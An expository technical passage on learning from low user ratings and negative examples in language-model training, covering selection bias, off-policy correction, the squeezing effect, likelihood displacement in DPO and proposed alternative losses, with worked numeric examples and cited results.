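Repeated prompts are more common where prompts are short and there is no conversation before them. In the data from Sokolov and colleagues, about 4% of the German product phrases had more than one English version. Reddit has the same structure on a much larger scale, since many people reply to the same comment. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, turned such replies into tens of millions of pairs to train a model that ranks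 responses. Early replies and replies in popular threads collect more votes, so they paired only replies to the same comment written within an hour of each other. They also required a minimum difference in votes between the two replies. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the lower-ranked one in a pair. An assistant's developer could similarly require both answers in a pair to come from the same version of the model and their ratings to differ by at least two stars.

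Pairs can also be made with random responses, which are easier to get. Gao and colleagues paired real replies with ones taken from elsewhere on Reddit to train a second model to recognise whether a reply fits its context. This doesn't help much with low ratings. A random response can serve as the rejected response when paired with a five-star answer, but a one-star answer needs a preferred response to the same prompt, and a random five-star response usually won't answer that prompt.

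### Pairing answers to different prompts

If a developer pairs good and bad responses without matching their prompts, a reward model can learn to favor certain tasks instead of better responses. Jung and colleagues describe an assistant that is good at writing and bad at coding, so most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. If a pair contains a five-star poem and a one-star Python program, a reward model can fit the ratings by learning what is wrong with the program or by learning to score poems above code. The second is easier to learn and fits nearly every pair. *CharacterFlywheel* reports this shortcut in practice. The share of positive ratings differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that reward models could identify the task instead of judging the reply.

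Training on such a pair doesn't improve the assistant much either. The poem and the program answer different prompts, so their probabilities belong to separate distributions. Making the poem more likely doesn't teach the model what to write when someone next asks for code.

Jung and colleagues don't match individual prompts. They train a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, whether it came from the thumbs-up or the thumbs-down set. Each bad response then gets this weight:

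probability that the prompt came from the thumbs-up set / probability that it came from the thumbs-down set

If 90% of the ratings on writing prompts are positive, a bad piece of writing gets a weight of 9. If only 10% are positive on coding prompts, a bad program gets a weight of 0.11. The weighted bad responses then have the same mix of topics as the good ones, so the topic no longer predicts the label. Jung and colleagues report that their method, which includes this weighting, did better than the alternatives on three datasets with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the weighting makes a bad piece of writing count 81 times as much as a bad program, even though users most want coding to improve.

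### Correcting for what users never saw or rated

Even clean, well-matched ratings cover only the responses that the assistant gave and users chose to rate. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls this selection bias. Suppose one in five unhappy users leaves a rating, but only one in twenty delighted users does. The 200 one-star ratings then represent 1,000 unhappy users, and the 550 five-star ratings represent 11,000 delighted ones.

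That calculation divides each count by the propensity, which is the chance that a user's rating ends up in the log. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) uses propensities to correct the ratings behind recommender systems. A developer would have to estimate them, which is hard because whether people rate depends on their opinion, and the opinions of those who don't rate are missing.

The probability that the assistant gave a particular response is easier to find, because the software can record it. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, explain how dividing the new model's probability of giving a response by the old model's corrects for the old model's tendency to give some responses more often than others. Swaminathan and Joachims also used this ratio.

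Say the old model gave the wrong answer, "two weeks", in 80 of 100 conversations about rice and the right answer, "three to four days", in the other 20. A wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1, so the old model's average is 0.2. A new model gives each answer half the time. Each right answer in the log therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the 20 of them add up to 50. Dividing by 100 conversations gives 0.5, which is the average the new model would get.

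The weights become very unstable for long answers. If the new model makes each token of a 400-token response 2% more likely than the old model did, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, so one user's click counts about 2,750 times.

The method fails if the old system always showed its most likely answer, as commercial translation services usually do. If the old model answered "two weeks" in all 100 conversations, every logged reward is 0, so the estimate for the new model is 0 whatever the weights, even though its true score is 0.5. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the error comes from the rewards for responses the old system could never give, here the missing 0.5 for "three to four days". Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, found that existing methods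 can fail catastrophically on such logs. They propose preventing the new system from giving responses that the old one couldn't, keeping its overall behaviour close to the old system's, or predicting the missing rewards.

The problem is milder for an assistant that samples its answers, because more of them get a chance to appear.

Logs of single best answers can still be useful for training. In simulations reported in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017), a translation system learned from such logs to translate TED talks. Its score rose by 2.02 BLEU points when a second model predicted the rewards of translations that nobody had seen, compared with 2.09 when the old system had sampled its translations. The log is more varied than it seems because the same words occur in translations of many different sentences. But the simulated ratings came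 from comparisons with correct translations and had none of the noise of real users' ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that similar methods also worked on eBay product titles with simulated ratings, and they blame the failure with real stars on unreliable ratings.

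## What happens when a response is pushed down and nothing is put in its place?

Suppose a developer trains on the one-star rice answer as a negative example without supplying a better answer. The probability of the rice answer falls, and since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, something else becomes more likely. Which answers gain probability depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities.

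### One step on four answers

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The arithmetic is easier to follow with four whole answers in place of 100,000 tokens, and with scores that training can change separately. If A is the low-rated answer, the loss is:

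log p_A = s_A − log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The slope of this loss is 1 − p_A for A's own score and −pᵢ for any other score. A gradient step moves each score against its slope, so a step of size h has two effects:

- A's score falls by h(1 − p_A).
- Every other score rises by h times that answer's own probability.

The likeliest alternative therefore gets the biggest rise, whether or not it is a good answer.

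Suppose the model gives "about two weeks" a probability of 0.50, "about ten days" 0.30, "three to four days" 0.15 and "a month" 0.05. With h = 1, the first score falls by 0.50 and the others rise by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The new probabilities are about 0.324, 0.433, 0.186 and 0.056. The most likely answer is now "about ten days", which is also wrong. The right answer gains less than 4 percentage points, while "about ten days" gains 13.

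The table shows what happens if the developer repeats the step, working out the score changes afresh each time.

| Steps | "About two weeks" | "About ten days" | "Three to four days" | "A month" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 59.8% | 20.1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 74.9% | 16.9% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 86.0% | 10.9% | 2.2% |
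| 5 | 0.2% | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

The right answer's probability peaks after two steps, and by the fourth it is lower than before training. If "three to four days" had started at 30% and "about ten days" at 15%, the same five steps would have raised the right answer's probability to 93.2%. The two cases differ only in the model's starting probabilities. Real training takes many small steps on many examples at once, so the shift is slower and less regular than in the table.

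### When the response was already unlikely

Now suppose the rating is a year old and a newer model gives "about two weeks" a probability of only 0.01. It gives "up to a week" 0.70, "three to four days" 0.20 and "until it smells off" 0.09. The same step with h = 1 changes these probabilities to about 0.002, 0.803, 0.139 and 0.056.

The low-rated answer's share was already tiny and fell by 0.8 percentage points, while the share of the favourite, "up to a week", rose by more than 10. Over nine-tenths of that gain came from the two unrated answers, including the right one. Their scores also rose, but their share of the total shrank because the favourite's score rose much more.

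For small steps, there is a simple test for which alternatives gain. An alternative becomes more likely only if its probability is greater than:

(sum of the squares of all the probabilities) − p_A

In the first example this comes to 0.365 − 0.50, which is negative, so every alternative gains. In the second it comes to 0.538 − 0.01, or about 0.53, and only "up to a week" is above that. The sum of squares is large when one answer has most of the probability, so the unrated answers are pushed down most when the model is confident and the low-rated response is already improbable.

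Old logs are likely to contain many such responses, because an earlier model wrote them and developers may since have fixed the fault that users disliked. Responses sampled from the current model are more often ones it is likely to give, as in the first example. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, finds the same problem with "easy negatives". The model already separates these rejected responses well from the chosen ones, so it can learn little more from them.

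### Why the push doesn't stop by itself

When a model imitates a good response, the steps shrink as the response's probability approaches 1, so training stabilises. But when training pushes A down, each step lowers its score by h(1 − p_A), which grows towards h as p_A approaches zero. In the five-step example, the score of "about two weeks" falls by 0.50 on the first step and by 0.99 on the last, when its probability is already below 1%.

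The loss also keeps improving, from −0.7 to −6.5 over the five steps. Each further step lowers it by about 2, because the score of "about two weeks" falls by nearly 1 and the score of "about ten days" rises by nearly 1. No user would notice if the probability of an answer fell from 0.2% to 0.002%, but the loss would improve substantially.

A developer can stop training early, add a constraint such as the reference model that Abdolmaleki and colleagues needed when they trained on bad examples alone, or use a loss that levels off, such as negative preference optimization (NPO). *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cites earlier reports that training on negatives alone becomes unstable. Its own measurements suggest that any useful effect on the model's answers may fade as training continues.

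### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this shift towards the model's favourite the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that a step against one label always makes the likeliest other label more probable. They then tried it on a classifier with 50 classes:

- When all classes were about equally likely, the others shared the lost probability evenly.
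- When a few classes were likely and the researchers pushed down the likeliest, the other likely classes gained and the rest hardly changed.
- When they instead pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the likeliest class gained and all the others fell, even those that had been fairly likely.

They used six small language models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, and 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. During training they tracked the log-probabilities of many other responses to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings, answers to different questions and random sentences.

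Almost all of these responses became less likely. Even the chosen ones tended to fall, an effect called likelihood displacement. To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while imitation training raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't have to form a good answer, or even a sentence, because the researchers picked each one separately, given the chosen response up to that point.

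This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pushing a response down, because DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the downward push, and they leave how the two pushes interact to later work. But the timing fits their explanation. When they ran imitation training first and then DPO with similar settings, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell much faster once DPO began. They also fell more steeply after longer imitation training, which had made the model more confident.

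They also tested a counterintuitive remedy on a model with 1.8 billion weights. They first trained it to imitate the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses would no longer be improbable. Before any DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with the ordinary version. After two passes of DPO, it won 52% according to Claude 3 Haiku. After four, it won 60% according to Claude and 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

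The gains are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and the two AI judges differ too much to be a reliable measure. Applied to a log of low ratings, the remedy would involve first training the model to say "about two weeks" and then training it not to say that.

### Similar responses fall together

In the four-answer example, each score can change independently. In a real model, all the scores depend on the same weights and on internal features that the model computes from the text so far. If two responses have similar features, a training step that lowers the score of one also lowers the score of the other.

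To be useful, a negative example must also affect responses similar to it. Ren and Sutherland observed this effect. Rephrasings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, although neither kind was in the training data.

Yet the similarity that matters in training may have little to do with what the user disliked. In their imitation experiments, training on one response written by ChatGPT also raised the probability of other ChatGPT-written responses, however different their meaning. If style matters that much, a step against the six paragraphs on rice could also lower the probability of six well-written paragraphs that end with the right number. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case with pairs, where training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". *ResRL*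 (2026) analyses how steps against wrong answers interfere with right ones in the model's output layer. It estimates how much their features overlap and uses the estimate to make training more cautious.

Another problem is that training pushes down every token in the rice answer, including hundreds of ordinary ones, such as those in "the", "rice" and "in the fridge". A token with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.01h from its score, so one example does little harm to grammar. But the same common words appear in thousands of negative examples, and the small reductions can add up. Where only one word fits, any other word that gains probability is likely to make the sentence less fluent.

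Every finished response also contains the token that ends it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies the effect of lowering that token's probability in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on answers it has sampled. The task was an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Responses grew longer early in training, and when the researchers trained on the positive and negative updates separately, only the negative ones reproduced the growth. They attribute it to a lower probability of all the tokens in bad responses, and of the ending token in particular. If the same happened with chat ratings, training against a response that a user rated low for being too long could help make later responses longer.

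Squeezing may also cause repetition. As the model's most likely tokens gain probability, it becomes more likely to generate the same phrase again and again. Ren and Sutherland suggest this might explain the repetition that others had observed. They saw fewer repetitive responses after applying their remedy, but they didn't show that squeezing was the cause.

### Training only on wrong answers can work

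The strongest evidence against this pessimism comes from training on math problems. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 7,500 problems. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked whether each answer was correct. In one version, the researchers trained only on the wrong answers, to make them less likely, and in another they trained only on the right answers.

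They measured how many test problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. These are the results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems:

| Test | Attempts | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 91.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
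| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 41.0 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |

With a single attempt, learning only from wrong answers worked about as well as learning only from right answers. PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use both, did little better on MATH, at 76.6% and 76.3%. With 256 attempts, the model that learned from wrong answers was clearly ahead of the one that learned from right answers, which had lost much of its variety. Some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. The rise from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, for example, is two problems out of 30.

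The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer directly. Trained only on wrong answers, it reached 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scored when it reasoned first. Training only on right answers brought no improvement.

Zhu and colleagues explain their success with nearly the same rule as in the rice example, in which each alternative's score rises in proportion to its probability. They see this as a strength, because the model tries alternatives to which it already assigns a relatively high probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the rule is a weakness, because it creates a "rich-get-richer" process that deprives less likely but valid lines of reasoning of probability and ends in an irreversible loss of variety.

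The two rice examples show how both can be right. In the first, pushing down the likeliest answer spreads the probabilities more evenly, at least for one step. In the second, pushing down an unlikely answer concentrates them further. Wrong answers that a model has just sampled will often resemble the first example. Zhu and colleagues found that variety stayed close to its original level throughout their negative-only training.

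Zhu and colleagues also minimise the probability of a wrong answer, p_A, rather than log p_A. This multiplies every change in the scores by p_A. For the answer at 1%, the step is a hundredth as large, so "up to a week" would rise from 70% to 70.1% instead of 80.3%. In practice, this scaling comes from sampling, because an answer with a 1% probability turns up about once in 100 tries. Their training code also stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen 20% below its value at sampling. This may be why they got better results without a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

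Performance declined noticeably when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline. The combined method matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem and reached 56.7% on AIME with 256 attempts.

Later work supports both sides. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that updates from worse-than-average answers were on average 28.0° from the overall direction of training, compared with 40.5° for better-than-average ones. This suggests that mistakes shape much of the learning, though the angles don't show which updates improved the model. But *SPS* (2026) finds squeezing in reinforcement learning too, when a few tokens already dominate. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a result by Plyusov and colleagues that a correct answer can lose probability under GRPO if the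 model doesn't sample it, even while correct answers as a whole become more likely.

### What user ratings lack

In Zhu and colleagues' setting, right answers take the place of wrong ones. The program can mark every possible answer as right or wrong, so the total probabilities of the two groups add up to 1. In theory, lowering the total for wrong answers is the same as raising the total for right ones. Training on wrong answers and training on right answers presumably give different results because each update uses a few sampled answers instead of all of them.

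A checker like this would solve the rice problem. It would mark "about ten days" as wrong as soon as the model produced it, so that answer couldn't just gain the probability that "about two weeks" lost. One step of size 1 on Zhu and colleagues' objective raises the probability of the right answer, "three to four days", from 15% to 17.6% and lowers the probability of both wrong answers. Further steps move the right answer towards 100%.

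A log of user ratings contains a one-star rating for "about two weeks" but perhaps no rating for "about ten days". To penalize the second answer, the developer would have to deploy the new model, wait for a user to object to that answer, which may never happen, and train again. In the mathematics experiments, an answer that isn't penalized is correct, but in a log it may only be unrated or convincing.

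Ratings also arrive late, so a low-rated response may be improbable under the current model, whereas Zhu and colleagues pushed down answers that the model had just produced. An old response can still be useful if the current model often makes the same mistake. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers had more influence than implausible ones in multiple-choice tests. During one critical phase of training, negative examples also improved the system much more per example than ordinary fine-tuning on right answers did. But a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, which a low rating does not provide.

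The models in the mathematics experiments also had good alternatives available. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of the MATH problems on the first attempt and almost all of them within 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative training refines a model's existing knowledge and doesn't add new behaviour. It can help even when the good alternatives aren't the model's most likely responses, since the AIME score rose from a base of only 6.1%, but 90% of first attempts on AIME were still wrong after training. For a question about a company's new refund policy, the model may have no correct answer available.

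Wrong answers from a different model can also help if they are used alongside right ones. *Harnessing Negative Signals* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 131,000 stored reasoning traces from a teacher model. The researchers first trained the model to imitate correct traces, then used correct and incorrect ones together. It reached 83.1% on a 500-problem version of MATH.

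## Does a preferred response in the pair solve the problem?

The developer might already have a better answer to the rice question and pair it with the one-star response. Training on such pairs often makes the preferred response less likely, even though it is meant to do the opposite. Ren and Sutherland observed this effect, which is called likelihood displacement.

### How DPO scores a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from an older procedure with two stages. In that procedure, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The ideal result has a simple form:

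π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

A developer can therefore read the reward off the language model's own probabilities, except for Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response and too expensive to compute. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, people prefer the chosen response with probability σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Subtracting one reward from the other removes Z(x) and leaves the DPO loss:

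loss = −log σ( β · [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The chosen response is y_w, for "winner", and the rejected one is y_l, for "loser". Each square bracket contains the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Because this change is measured from the reference model, every pair begins with the same loss, even if the model initially favours the rejected response. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, because a smaller change is enough to lower the loss.

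The subtraction that removes Z(x) also removes any other term the two responses share, so the loss stays the same if both log-probabilities fall by 10.

### A better loss and a less likely answer

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22, and β is 0.1. Before training, both brackets are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. After some training, the log-probabilities are −25 and −40. The chosen response has changed by −5 and the rejected one by −18:

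loss = −log σ(0.1 · (−5) − 0.1 · (−18)) = −log σ(1.3) ≈ 0.241

The loss has fallen by almost two-thirds, but the chosen response is now e⁵, or about 150, times less likely. Very different outcomes produce the same loss:

| Chosen response (from −20) | Rejected response (from −22) | Widening of the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −22 | 13 | 0.241 |
| −15 | −30 | 13 | 0.241 |
| −20 | −35 | 13 | 0.241 |
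| −25 | −40 | 13 | 0.241 |

A response with a log-probability of −20 has a probability of about one in 500 million, so hardly any user would have seen that exact wording anyway. A fall in its probability matters if other good answers also become less likely, as Ren and Sutherland observed when they tracked rephrasings.

### Why the chosen response falls

Each DPO step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength. But both responses depend on the same weights, so each push also moves the other response. Let g_w be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and g_l the same for the rejected response. A small step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to:

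- chosen: g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l
- rejected: g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

The product g_w · g_l is large when the two responses depend on the weights in similar ways. If g_w · g_w is 4, g_l · g_l is 9 and g_w · g_l is 5, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 4. The gap between them widens by 3, so the loss falls.

DPO also makes the steps smaller as the gap between the two responses widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this scaling. But it weakens the push toward the chosen response as much as the push away from the rejected one, so it doesn't protect the chosen response.

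*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can minimise the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. In the worked example, the chosen response can add at most 20 to the gap, because a log-probability can't rise above zero, while the rejected response can keep widening the gap because its log-probability can fall without limit.

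The penalty for leaving the reference model may not prevent this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. A penalty over all possible responses is smallest when nothing changes, but a penalty over just the two in a pair is smallest when each falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solutions to the weaker objective leave both responses at or below that level. This condition is easy to meet, because the dataset has only two responses per prompt and leaves out countless others.

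### "No" rather than "Never"

Other researchers had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the imitation training that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it still occurs without these complications. They took statements with which a model had to agree or disagree in one token. After brief imitation training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training:

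| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
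| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The chosen token lost probability in every run, and displacement also occurred when the researchers skipped the imitation training. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Even a large fall can be benign, as when Llama's "Yes" almost vanished but "yes" took its place. For the rice question, displacement would be benign if "three to four days" lost probability to "3–4 days", and catastrophic if it lost it to "ten days".

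The catastrophic cases occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. To score a token, a model multiplies its internal features by a list of numbers that belongs to that token. Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how mild it is. "Yes" is (2, 1), "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−3, 0). A step that favours "No" over "Never" moves the features in the direction of the difference between them, which is (1, 1). The scores then change as follows:

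- "No" changes by −2 + 1 = −1.
- "Never" changes by −3 + 0 = −3.
- "Yes" changes by 2 + 1 = +3.

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more. "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it also means moving partly towards "Yes". These numbers are invented, and real models have thousands of such dimensions, but Razin and colleagues derive the same rule. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction from the rejected token to the preferred one.

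### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in a set called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

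After DPO, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training requests, down from 80.5%. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training. The training aimed only at refusal, without the compromise with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" over "Never", shifted probability to answers that complied. Training only on pairs with two compliant answers caused the same problem.

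User ratings could easily produce such pairs. If one user gives a curt refusal one star and another gives a politer refusal of the same request five stars, the developer might pair the two responses to teach politeness. The experiment suggests that training on such a pair could make the model comply more often.

### Predicting displacement from similarity

To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Adding up the model's internal features at every token of the chosen response gives a vector H_w, and doing the same for the rejected response gives H_l. The score is:

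CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

The score is the earlier expression for the change in the chosen response, with the sign reversed and the model's features in place of the gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. A developer can calculate the score for a whole dataset by running the model over the data once, without any training.

The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score. They trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. For every model, the chosen responses lost more probability with each higher-scoring group. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the features at the end of the two responses.

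In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between the features of different responses were positive, so each extra rejected token tends to raise the score. A pair with six rejected paragraphs about rice and one chosen line would probably score high. The researchers divided by the response lengths when they applied the score to the refusal data, to avoid filtering by length alone.

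Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs would leave little data for a developer whose rating log contains few. The score also depends on the model, so a new model needs a new ranking. Razin and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering improves a general assistant, and they note that DPO has improved many models, so displacement may often be benign.

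### Changing the loss

Other remedies keep the pairs and change the loss. In the worked example, the chosen response fell from −20 to −25 and the rejected one from −22 to −40. The table shows how several losses respond to these same changes:

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.241 |
| DPO with an imitation term, α = 1 | 20.693 | 25.241 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 1.463 |
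| DPO-Shift, factor 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.356 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The best-known remedy adds the imitation loss for the chosen response, −α · log π(y_w | x), which penalizes any drop in that response's probability. In the example, α has to be above about 0.09 for the drop to raise the total loss. But Cho and colleagues show that the added term easily dominates training. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes the chosen response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the ratio grows as DPO's steps shrink. Training then becomes mostly imitation, so the model may overfit or drift from the reference model. It also copies any errors in the chosen response. In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate more.

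DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. The term inside σ becomes:

r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w)

Here r_w and r_l are β times the changes in the two log-probabilities, so they are −0.5 and −1.8 in the example. With λ = 5, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises to 1.463. The chosen response's log-probability can still rise as in ordinary DPO, but the developer has to tune λ as well. Cho and colleagues object that a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability can still outweigh the penalty. If it fell to −70 instead of −40, the loss would be about 0.15, even with the chosen response still at −25.

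In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply r_l by a factor between 0 and 1, so that making the rejected response less likely improves the loss less. They calculate that if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs they tested, one such step leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would. However, the gap between the responses is smaller, so the model learns less about which one is better. They recommend a factor close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The method weakens the incentive to lower the rejected response but does not remove it. In the table, the loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.356 while the chosen response becomes 150 times less likely.

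Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. In the loss, they replace the model's probability for that response with a weighted average of the model's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal weights, this average is always at least half the reference model's probability. For a dataset with a single pair, they prove that with these weights the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability, provided each training step lowers the loss.

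Pipano and colleagues instead replace the penalty that DPO is derived from with one that is smallest when a response's probability doesn't change. Their loss, SquaredPO, levels off much sooner. With the chosen response's log-probability fixed at −20, the rejected response's has to fall by 13 for the DPO loss to reach 0.241, but by only about 1.9 for the SquaredPO loss. Lowering it much further barely reduces that loss. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts.

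Most of these results come from the inventors of the methods. The results show that displacement can be reduced, but not which loss would work best on pairs from user ratings.

### Changing only what was wrong

A developer can also change the pairs so that the two responses differ only in the error. For example, an editor could keep all six paragraphs about rice and replace only "about two weeks" with "three to four days", which makes the mistake easy to see. Every token before the correction then has the same probability in both responses and cancels out of the gap. The model can't lower the loss by learning to write shorter answers or to drop the hygiene advice.

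But the model has read the same text up to the point where the two versions diverge, so its features there are identical. "No" and "Never" caused trouble in the same situation. "Two" and "three" are both small numbers, so a training step that favours one over the other might raise the probability of "five" the most. If more text follows the correction, training also pushes the probabilities of nearly identical sentences in opposite directions.

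*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested edited pairs on a larger scale. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer while keeping most of it intact. The revision was used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. For comparison, the researchers also paired two of Llama's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo picking the better one, and paired Llama's answers with ones GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

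They trained with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero, which is −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l). Because each response has its own term, lowering the rejected response's r_l can reduce the loss by at most 0.5, and any fall in the chosen response's r_w increases it. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on two 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41% before training. "Best" is the result from the best of 18 saved versions of each model, so it looks better than a typical result.

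| Pairs | Training | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Llama's answer and its revision | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| Two of Llama's answers | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| Two of Llama's answers | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
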